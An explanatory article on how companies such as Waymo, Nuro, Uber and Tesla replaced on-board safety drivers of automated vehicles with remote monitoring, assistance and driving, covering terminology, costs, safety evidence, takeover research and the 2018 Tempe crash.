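# Remote Supervision of Automated Vehicles in Place of an On-Board Safety Driver

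## What the safety driver did and which remote roles take over the work

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer system can drive for some or all of a journey. Developers first tested these vehicles on public roads with a safety driver aboard. This was a trained person, usually in the driver's seat, who watched the system and took over when it made a mistake. Some operators now run vehicles with nobody in that seat. People in control centres, often many miles away, support these vehicles over mobile networks, using camera images, vehicle data and maps. "Remote supervision" is a loose name for several jobs these people do, only some of which resemble the safety driver's.

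### The system that drives

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. J3016 defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time.

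An ADS usually works only under certain conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a truck that may run only by day, on prescribed roads, between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away. If the truck is about to leave those conditions, or if a part fails, the trip has to end safely in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

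SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 matters most for remote supervision. A Level 3 ADS does all the driving but depends on a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. In SAE's example, a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. A Level 5 ADS can do the same with no ODD limits.

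These levels describe what a manufacturer intends its system to do, and no test can establish them. A test vehicle designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while it needs a safety driver to supervise it. The safety driver is there in case the system does not perform as intended. Removing the driver takes away one protection against such failures but does not change the vehicle's level.

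### The crew on board

In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) at TRL, a transport research company, broke down the work of the on-board crew. They did this for Project Endeavour, a British programme to speed up the adoption of automated vehicle services, and drew on national trial guidelines, job advertisements and interviews with people in the industry. In trials at the time, each vehicle carried a safety driver and a test assistant, who monitored the system on a display.

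The safety driver watched the road for the whole trip, in both automated and manual mode. The test assistant monitored the system's software, position estimate and cybersecurity, logged data, and told the driver about anything unusual. Noticing errors required watching both the road and the system, and knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Belgium's guidelines therefore called for an excellent understanding of the technology's limits, practice at closed sites, and training in hazardous situations and in switching between manual and automated driving. When something went wrong, the safety driver took full control. If the driver was incapacitated, the assistant could press an emergency stop button.

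BSI's *Safety driver* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adds the duty of keeping the vehicle within its ODD. If fog came down on a vehicle designed for clear weather, the safety driver was supposed to end automated driving whether or not the ADS had detected the change.

Much of the remaining work had little to do with driving. Crews inspected vehicles before and after trips, refuelled or charged them and made small repairs. They also looked after passengers, and in Belgium either the driver or the trial organisation had to tell passengers that the vehicle was a prototype. Crews spoke to police and emergency services, managed emergencies and wrote incident reports. British law gives drivers further duties, such as making sure that a child in the front seat wears a seat belt. A driverless service has to assign each of these tasks, including many that a person on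 board could do without advance planning.

The United Kingdom and Belgium expected the safety driver to be alert and in a normal driving posture, whereas German law, as Kalaiyarasan and colleagues summarised it, required the driver to take over immediately when necessary but not to concentrate constantly. The British trial standard, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, applies where a person inside the vehicle continuously monitors it and its surroundings and can intervene at once. A safety driver can still miss a hazard, as when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 with a safety driver aboard.

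### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

A remote operator is any person outside the vehicle who watches, advises or drives it over a network. The term does not specify which of these the person does.

Remote monitoring means watching one or more vehicles continuously to notice problems. BSI (2023) defined it as continual oversight from beyond line of sight. For example, a person might watch the camera views of three campus shuttles for a blocked route or a door that has not closed. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) do not treat monitoring as a separate role. They argue that people monitor effectively only when they know what to detect and how to react, so monitoring is part of whatever action may follow it.

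Remote assistance means giving information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. At unexpected roadworks, the assistant might instead supply a new path for the ADS to follow. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

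Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) describes a shuttle bus that stops at a junction with poor sightlines and unclear right-of-way markings. The remote operator opens the camera views, takes direct control and drives the bus through.

Remote driving demands more of the network than remote assistance does. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues concluded that remote driving needs a stable connection with low latency (delay) at all times, and even lower latency at higher speeds. An assistant who only sends advice can cope with an occasional lag. The kind of help a vehicle needs also reflects what its ADS can do. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) compares two driverless vehicles that need help to get past an obstacle. The vehicle that needs a remote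 driver is Level 3, and the one that needs only instructions is Level 4.

### One act under several names

Terms for remote roles vary between countries, and the differences affect how a task is classified. Under BSI (2023), a person who watches a single vehicle on a screen with one hand on a stop button is driving remotely even before pressing it, because remote driving includes monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". SAE's definition lists braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes, and does not single out this kind of monitoring in the same way. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues use the term "remote emergency intervention" for pressing the button, and treat it and remote driving as separate types of remote control.

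Shi and colleagues propose classifying such cases by where the vehicle processes the operator's input. An ADS senses its surroundings, plans a movement and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. Input counts as assistance if it enters at the sensing or planning stage, because the ADS still executes the movement, and as driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The stop button could be either under this test, depending on its wiring. So could a steering wheel, since an operator might turn one only to show that an object is harmless, and the software could use this input without moving the car's wheels. The equipment on a control desk therefore reveals little about whether the operator is driving or assisting.

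SAE allows a remote driver to stand beside the vehicle or sit in its back seat, while the British definitions require the operator to be beyond line of sight. The British definition of assistance is also wider in one respect, because BSI (2023) includes advice to passengers and other road users, though it rules out immediate safety-critical intervention. BSI withdrew this edition of its vocabulary in March 2025, so the wording is evidence of British usage but may not be current.

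German law has a role called the technical supervisor, which Shi and colleagues classify as remote assistance. When the vehicle reports that it cannot continue, the supervisor either releases a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggests another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and may refuse it. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle but generally need not monitor it continuously. Germany has permitted remote driving since December 2025 under a separate ordinance, limited to five years. *Remote Management* (Plum, 2024), a presentation from the German federal road research institute, also distinguishes assistance, which recommends or releases individual manoeuvres, from remote driving, which is complete control of the vehicle. Plum uses "teleoperation" for both, a word SAE avoids because writers use it inconsistently.

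A company's report that it has "remote assistance" does not establish whether anyone watches the vehicle between requests or whether that person could stop it.

### Who does the work once the seat is empty

Kalaiyarasan and colleagues compared the crew's responsibilities with those of two remote jobs, remote assistance and remote control. They assigned constant monitoring, staying ready to intervene, taking full control and making an emergency stop to remote control but not to remote assistance, and they assigned repairs to neither. SAE expects a Level 4 ADS to monitor its own performance, stay within its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition without help. It places breakdowns and contact with the police under "fleet operations", the general management of a driverless fleet.

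| Task | On board | With the seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road throughout the trip | Safety driver | The ADS, plus a remote operator if the service has continuous monitoring |
| Watch the software and its fault messages | Test assistant | The ADS; a remote assistant can also read the data |
| Keep the vehicle within its ODD | Safety driver | The ADS |
| Notice an error that the ADS has missed | Safety driver, with the test assistant's help | Nobody, if the service has only on-request assistance; otherwise a remote operator who monitors continuously |
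| Make an emergency stop after such an error | Safety driver or test assistant | Nobody, if the service has only on-request assistance; otherwise a remote operator with a stop control |
| Take over after a fault or at the edge of the ODD | Safety driver | The ADS, by reaching a minimal risk condition; a remote driver may then move the vehicle |
| Interpret a scene that the ADS cannot resolve | Safety driver | Remote assistant |
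| Help passengers | Both | A remote operator by voice or video; a roadside crew for physical help |
| Deal with police and others at the scene | Both | A remote operator by voice; a roadside crew if someone must attend |
| Inspect, repair and recover the vehicle | Both | Depot staff or a roadside crew |

Physical tasks still have to be done at the vehicle. A remote operator can tell a police officer how to move a stopped vehicle but cannot change its tyre. Even in Germany, where the technical supervisor has duties in recovering a vehicle, staff carry out those duties on site. With no safety driver on board, someone has to travel to the vehicle to do this work.

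The two "nobody" entries concern safety more directly, and they may be less clear-cut in practice. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues wanted remote assistants to learn how to stop a vehicle in an emergency, although they did not make the assistants responsible for doing so.

### Noticing errors and answering requests

A safety driver compared what the vehicle was doing with what it ought to do, whether or not the ADS had detected a problem. With remote assistance, a person normally looks at the scene only after the ADS has detected that it cannot manage, sent a request and waited for a response. SAE uses the example of a fire alarm to distinguish monitoring from receptivity. Someone who responds to the alarm was receptive to it, but need not have been monitoring it.

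On-request assistance is much better at correcting an ADS that is too cautious than one that fails to recognize a hazard. If the ADS mistakes an empty bag for a solid obstacle, it stops and requests help, and a remote assistant can correct the mistake after some delay. If it mistakes a solid obstacle for a bag, it drives on and sends no request. A safety driver might see the obstacle and brake, but the remote assistant has no reason to open the camera view.

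The safety engineer Philip Koopman made a similar point in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He says remote assistants are not responsible for safety-critical functions, so frequent requests for help may make a service expensive without making it unsafe. The danger is that a vehicle misinterprets a situation, doesn't detect the error, and keeps driving without requesting help.

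Defenders of on-request assistance can correctly reply that, by definition, a Level 4 ADS that works as designed needs no supervision. But classifying an ADS as Level 4 doesn't establish how often it makes errors it fails to detect.

Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive assistance, which follows a request, from proactive assistance, in which the operator identifies the need and acts on it, for instance by deactivating a defective vehicle. Proactive assistance restores some of the safety driver's function, but only while someone is watching. Shi and colleagues consider watching mandatory when an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS had detected an object there. The vehicle may then disregard the object and move outside its ODD, where it can no longer avoid collisions reliably, so the assistant also has to notice errors until the vehicle is back within its ODD.

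## Why operators took the supervisor out of the vehicle

Removing the safety driver gives up some protection against errors that the ADS doesn't detect. Operators accept this partly because staffing every vehicle is expensive, particularly in a service that runs day and night, and partly because some new vehicles have no place for a driver. These commercial and design reasons are separate from the safety argument, which is that the ADS no longer needs anyone ready to take over.

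### The cost of one person per vehicle

If a supervisor costs *w* dollars an hour and serves *N* vehicles at once, supervision costs *w*/*N* per vehicle-hour. A safety driver serves only one vehicle, so the cost is *w*. If *w* is $30, each vehicle-hour costs $30 to supervise with a safety driver, $3 when a remote supervisor serves 10 vehicles and 75 cents when the supervisor serves 40.

Someone still has to clean the cars, charge them and answer customers, which costs *c* per vehicle-hour. Removing the safety driver also adds a cost, *r*, for control desks, network connections and roadside crews. The crews do jobs that the driver did in passing, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. A vehicle-hour therefore costs *w* + *c* with a safety driver and *w*/*N* + *c* + *r* with a remote supervisor.

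The table uses $8 for *c* and $4 for *r*. All the amounts are invented for illustration and exclude the costs of the vehicle, energy and insurance.

| Arrangement | Supervision | Cleaning, charging, support | Desks, network, roadside crews | Total per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board | $30.00 | $8 | $0 | $38.00 |
| Remote, one vehicle each | $30.00 | $8 | $4 | $42.00 |
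| Remote, 10 vehicles each | $3.00 | $8 | $4 | $15.00 |
| Remote, 40 vehicles each | $0.75 | $8 | $4 | $12.75 |

If each remote supervisor watches only one vehicle, the service costs more than it did with a supervisor on board, because the operator pays the same wage plus *r*. The operator could offset this by switching supervisors to another car while the first one charges, or by putting the desks where wages are lower. In this example, one-to-one remote supervision would break even if the supervisor cost $26 an hour. But the operator would still pay one person for every moving car, so the large savings come only from sharing supervisors between vehicles.

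Most of those savings come from the first increases in *N*. Going from one vehicle per supervisor to 10 saves $27 per vehicle-hour, while going from 10 to 40 saves only another $2.25. But for a fleet of 4,000 vehicles running at all hours, $2.25 adds up to about $79 million a year. A large operator therefore has a reason to keep raising *N* even after supervision has become a minor cost, although each increase leaves a supervisor less attention for each vehicle.

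At the end of April 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles and was completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Electrek. That is about 24 trips per vehicle per day, or one an hour, so a safety driver costing $30 an hour would add roughly $30 to each trip. The Dallas Express reported an average fare of less than a third of that, $9.81, for 29 of Tesla's early rides in Dallas, based on rides logged by Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website. The sample is tiny, and new services often charge low fares.

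### Night service and cars without controls

A week has 168 hours, so keeping a safety driver in one vehicle at all times takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. The software company Nuro still managed to test robotaxis around the clock for almost a year with a safety driver in every one, as Faisal reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026).

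The case for round-the-clock service is therefore mostly the labour-cost argument again, though the vehicle's price strengthens it. Nuro's software drives the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV that starts at $81,750 without automated-driving equipment. Kothari, in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, points out that such a car has to stay busy to earn back its price. At four in the morning, a few fares may be enough to justify running a car that is already paid for, but not enough to pay a driver as well.

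Some vehicles have no place for a safety driver. Fortune (2020) reported that Nuro was building a delivery vehicle, the R2, with no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. Amazon's Zoox robotaxi has four seats that face inward. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put dozens of its Cybercabs, which also lack a steering wheel and pedals, on the streets of Austin, Texas.

Leaving out the controls frees space and saves parts, but it doesn't show that the ADS is ready. Nuro first tested in Houston with Toyota Priuses that carried safety drivers, and planned to replace those cars with the R2. A company that follows this order has to decide that the software can drive without a safety driver before it switches vehicles. That decision is harder to reverse, because putting a safety driver back would require a different car. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that Cybercab passengers have no way to take control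 in an emergency.

### The evidence that nobody needs to be ready

To justify removing the safety driver on safety grounds, a company has to show that its automated driving system works as designed. Many companies do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aurora, which develops self-driving vehicles, reviews its evidence this way before running them with or without an operator on board.

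Other companies describe similar processes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria, which the company applies before major software updates and before it adds new areas or vehicle types. Nuro tests in "dozens of validation categories" before it approves driverless operation. Motional (2021) had TÜV SÜD, an independent technical assessor, examine its system before empty-seat tests in Las Vegas. Motional says its own staff spent more than 100,000 hours on the safety evaluation.

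If a computer or brake circuit fails, a safety driver can try to stop the vehicle. With nobody aboard, the vehicle needs backup systems and a way to detect its own faults. The truck developer Waabi therefore added duplicate power distribution, computing, steering and braking to a small fleet, along with onboard fault monitoring, before it ran trucks without a driver on a closed course.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with no one supervising on board and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

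If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*n*. A clean record of 380,000 miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than about one incident in 127,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total had passed one million miles by 3 September. Even if all of those miles were clean, the limit would be about one incident in 333,000 miles. American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for each road death, so neither total is much evidence about fatal crashes. "Notable" is also Tesla's own word, and outsiders can't tell which incidents it excludes.

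The safety cases are more thorough, but they are also hard for outsiders to check. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when a car is ready (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). Zoox's safety case framework, published in August 2026, describes how engineers identify hazards, test for failures, measure risk and decide whether a change is safe to deploy.

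Two weeks earlier, Zoox had won federal approval to charge for rides in its cars without manual controls. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the company had given no detailed evidence that the cars could operate safely. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that "there really was no data behind the promises". A published framework answers only part of this objection, because it describes how a company reaches its decision and need not include the results.

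Most of this evidence is about the ADS. It supports removing the on-board safety driver on the grounds that the system rarely makes a dangerous error, but it provides little information about whether a remote operator would notice one.

### How Nuro, Lucid and Uber emptied the seat

Companies usually remove the safety driver in steps. They begin by testing on public roads with a driver who can correct the ADS, and engineers study each takeover. Engineers can't see what the vehicle would have done without the takeover, so they estimate it in simulation. On closed courses, they can stage encounters too dangerous to seek out in traffic. Companies then obtain permits, test on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, offer rides to employees and finally carry paying passengers.

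The robotaxi programme of Nuro, Lucid and Uber has gone through most of these steps in little more than a year. Nuro supplies the ADS, Lucid builds the car, and Uber will own and operate the fleet. The first test cars arrived in September 2025. People were still driving them manually in late October, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Automated driving on public roads began in December with an operator supervising, according to Chowdhry's *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (2026).

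In April 2026, selected Uber employees began ordering rides through the company's app, with a safety operator still behind the wheel. Employees were therefore riding before any car ran empty on public roads. In May, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro a permit to test the Lucid without a safety driver. The permit covered two counties south of San Francisco, at speeds up to 45 mph, day or night, according to Electrek. Nuro still could not carry passengers without a safety driver or charge them for trips, EVMagz reported.

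Nuro waited about six months before announcing that it had used the permit. Before testing without a driver on public roads, it ran driverless cars on its closed course in Las Vegas, where it tested encounters with pedestrians and road users who failed to give way. It also ran large-scale simulations.

On 24 November 2026 the three companies announced that they had begun testing with no one in the driver's seat on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will take the first driverless rides, and the public launch is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In January the companies had hoped to carry customers before the end of 2026. In Houston, their other test city, safety operators remain behind the wheel.

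The fleet for these tests has more than 100 cars, and Kothari reports that all of them have hardware and software upgrades over the cars in the previous phase. Nuro collected at least some of its supervised miles on an earlier version of the system, so it has to show that the results from those miles still hold for the version that now drives alone.

Other arrangements replace parts of the operator's job. A screen shows passengers why the car has stopped, such as to wait for pedestrians, and they can contact support or request that the car pull over. According to Nuro's guidance for emergency services, the operator in its older Prius test cars can hand over documents in person. When no operator is aboard, responders call a hotline and speak to remote staff. In their accounts of the November announcement, Kothari, Faisal and GeekRadar do not give the number of cars per remote operator or say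 whether anyone watches the cars continuously.

### How Tesla moved its monitor

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a "safety monitor". Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what control the monitors had, if any, or whether someone was at times driving the cars remotely. According to InsideEVs, other Tesla staff followed in chase cars. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla kept safety drivers behind the wheel.

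In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was testing cars with nobody aboard. On 22 January 2026 he announced the first passenger rides in Austin without a monitor in the car. According to Claims Journal (2026), Elluswamy said that only "a few" of the vehicles would run this way at first. Robotaxi Tracker found one car giving these rides on the first day and eight a month later.

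*The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) described Tesla staff monitoring the robotaxis from at least one chase car, which a passenger's video had shown. This costs more than leaving the monitor in the passenger seat, since each ride needs a second car as well as the staff in it. Tesla saved no labour on those rides. Removing the monitor from the robotaxi makes more sense as a test of the car with no staff on board, or as publicity.

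A monitor in a chase car could still notice some errors, such as the robotaxi drifting out of its lane or running a red light, but was perhaps much less able than a safety driver to correct them. The monitor watched from behind, and Hurd does not report any means of stopping the robotaxi from the second car.

Hurd thinks a change in Tesla's software made the company more confident. Earlier versions handed control to the driver at once when they met certain errors, while the newer software keeps trying to recover by itself. A car with an empty driver's seat needs something like this, because nobody is there to take over. Fewer handovers are weak evidence of fewer mistakes, though, because the change affects only errors that the software detects.

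Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026, again with nobody in the front seats. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running entirely without onboard monitors until August, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. It is unclear when the chase cars stopped following, or whether all of them have. Tesla and the tracking sites use "unsupervised" to mean that no safety driver or monitor is aboard, though people may still be watching from elsewhere.

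### How far the change has gone

In September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles running without safety drivers in 14 US cities, and Tesla had more than 200 in six, according to The Texas Tribune. At the end of April, Waymo had about 3,000 in ten cities and Tesla had 25 in three. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and still needed state and local approval before it could charge fares.

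Counts of Tesla's fleet vary with the method used. The total of more than 200 comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which can miss cars that nobody reports. Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas by 28 May, and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By early September Tesla's registrations had reached 420, including 45 Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Some registered cars may not be in service, so the figure of 420 probably overstates the working fleet.

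Uber plans to buy at least 35,000 of the Lucid robotaxis over six years. Running 35,000 cars at once would require 35,000 supervisors on duty if each supervised one vehicle, but only 875 if each supervised 40.

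## How well a supervisor inside the vehicle performs

A fair test of remote supervision compares it with the safety driver it replaces, and safety drivers perform unevenly. Companies estimate from simulations that safety drivers have prevented dozens of collisions, and in road tests they typically respond to an alarm in about a second. But their attention can lapse when the ADS rarely errs, and some errors leave even an attentive person too little time to respond.

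### From noticing an error to correcting it

Suppose an ADS lets a car drift towards a parked van. The safety driver has to notice the drift and judge whether the ADS will correct it. If a correction seems unlikely, the driver must move their hands to the wheel or a foot to the brake, then steer or slow enough to miss the van without hitting anything else.

Delay at any step leaves the driver less room to make the correction. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *t* is the time the driver takes to notice, judge and move, and *a* is the deceleration under braking. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet a second, and hard braking stops it in about 75 feet. Braking after three seconds instead of one increases the total stopping distance from about 141 feet to about 273 feet.

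A supervisor's correction can also cause a crash. One Uber test driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

A safety driver on board has some advantages over a remote supervisor. The driver sees the road directly, can turn to check a blind spot, feels the car brake or swerve, and hears horns and sirens. The wheel and pedals also work without network delay.

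The nighttime crash in Tempe shows how much a direct view can matter. On video from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian appears about two seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the safety driver had a clear line of sight to her for at least 5.6 seconds, and that the street looked considerably brighter in person than on the recording. In a later test, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test overstates what a driver would notice at 45 mph. Newer cameras may do better in the dark.

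### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the vehicle asks for help to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. This measure excludes the time the car then needs to slow down or change course.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. The widest set of figures it reports comes from an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. It also summarises 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' road-test records, in which the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and averaged 1.14 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 180 feet in 2.72 seconds and 75 feet in 1.14 seconds.

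Part of the difference may arise because many simulator studies give ordinary drivers a video or a phone call to attend to before the alarm sounds, whereas test drivers are trained and should already be watching the road. Traffic also affects response times. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task responded in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Some responses are much slower than the average, and these matter most for safety.

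Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 652 takeovers after system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz test cars in California. The drivers took over in about 0.83 seconds on average. California's rules count from the moment the car alerts the driver, so the figure leaves out the time a driver would need to notice a problem without an alert. In SAE's terms, it measures receptivity to an alarm and is little guide to monitoring.

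*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied errors that trigger no alarm. Participants supervised a simulated car as it steered itself round a bend. At some point the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift, sometimes barely and sometimes fast enough to need a quick response. Participants had to notice the drift and pull a paddle to take control. In some trials they also had to count target letters they heard.

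Earlier laboratory studies had found that people respond to such silent failures in about one to two seconds when the need to steer is obvious. Mole and colleagues found that responses came later when the drift was milder, and varied between people and from one attempt to the next. When they built this variation into a model, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The task was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because each trial lasted 15 seconds and contained some steering error, so participants never had to stay alert through hours of faultless driving.

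The type of hazard also matters. In a simulator experiment reported in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres when they encountered a moving pedestrian than when they came upon a crash scene. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task affected their control of the car less than the type of hazard did.

### What safety drivers have prevented

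Engineers can also use takeover simulations to estimate how many collisions safety drivers prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) does this for 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Nearly all of those miles were driven in 2019 with a safety driver aboard, and 65,000 were driverless.

For each disengagement (any point at which automated driving ended), they fed the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day. They then simulated the next few seconds and checked whether the car's path overlapped anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time.

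The results include 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, counting even a pedestrian who walked into a stationary car. In 27 of the simulated cases, the driver's intervention prevented contact. In the other two, the vehicles still touched, but the simulated impact without the driver's intervention was somewhat worse.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
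| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Safety drivers did best where they could see the conflict developing ahead or beside them. In four of the angled cases, the Waymo was slowing to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, while in simulation the ADS turned into the other car's path. Safety drivers could do much less about rear-end collisions, because in most of them someone ran into a Waymo that had stopped or was slowing down.

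Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated. In one simulation, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues did not expect any of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. The count includes disengagements for any reason, and a driver who waits to be certain may wait too long, so the figure doesn't show that the drivers judged poorly. An unnecessary takeover by a driver on board usually does little harm.

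These are Waymo's own estimates, and they depend on its model of how other people react. The model gave each road user a single response, but a slightly slower or faster response could turn a near miss into a collision. The figures also describe 2019 software, so they don't show how often today's ADS needs a supervisor to intervene.

Dixit and colleagues reported an earlier estimate from Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo. Google's drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons in about 424,000 miles in 2014 and 2015, and its simulations indicated that 13 of those cases would have ended in a collision. By that estimate, the drivers prevented about one collision every 33,000 miles, compared with one every 226,000 miles in Phoenix. The roads and simulation methods differed, but the software had probably also improved a great deal. A safety driver working full-time and averaging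 25 mph would take more than four years to cover 226,000 miles.

### Why attention declines when errors are rare

Long stretches without an error make supervision harder. Since the 1940s, when Mackworth studied radar operators, psychologists have known that people get worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The decrement is more likely when the task is undemanding and signals are rare.

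Supervising a good ADS has both features. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* notes that Waymo reported one disengagement for every 13,182 miles in California in 2019. The state counts only certain safety-relevant disengagements. At 25 mph, a full-time safety driver would go about three months between reported disengagements.

People who rarely see a system fail come to trust it and check it less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as test cars accumulated more automated miles, and they took this as a sign of growing trust. Supervisors may also get bored, and *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes bored people as vulnerable to both drowsiness and distraction, and likely to turn to tasks unrelated to driving.

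Ordinary drivers have the same difficulty with partial automation. They must keep watching the road, much as a safety driver does, but they lack a safety driver's training. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact.

If the ADS improves enough, supervised driving can become safer even when the supervisor becomes less attentive. If the ADS makes *e* serious errors per million miles and the supervisor misses a share *m* of them, then *e* × *m* errors go uncorrected. Suppose an early system makes 10 errors and its supervisor misses 10%, which leaves one. If a better system makes one error and a complacent supervisor misses 40%, only 0.4 remain, even though the supervisor is four times as likely to miss each error. The danger is greatest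 when people trust the ADS before it has improved enough to justify that trust.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with one safety driver aboard hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from vehicle data and video of the safety driver.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
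| 5.6 | The ADS detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the crash site |
| 1.2 | The ADS determines that a collision is imminent and, by design, holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the ADS starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer left |
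| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The ADS kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to give the safety driver a chance to take over. But the alarm came far too late to help, so the safety driver had to notice the pedestrian unprompted.

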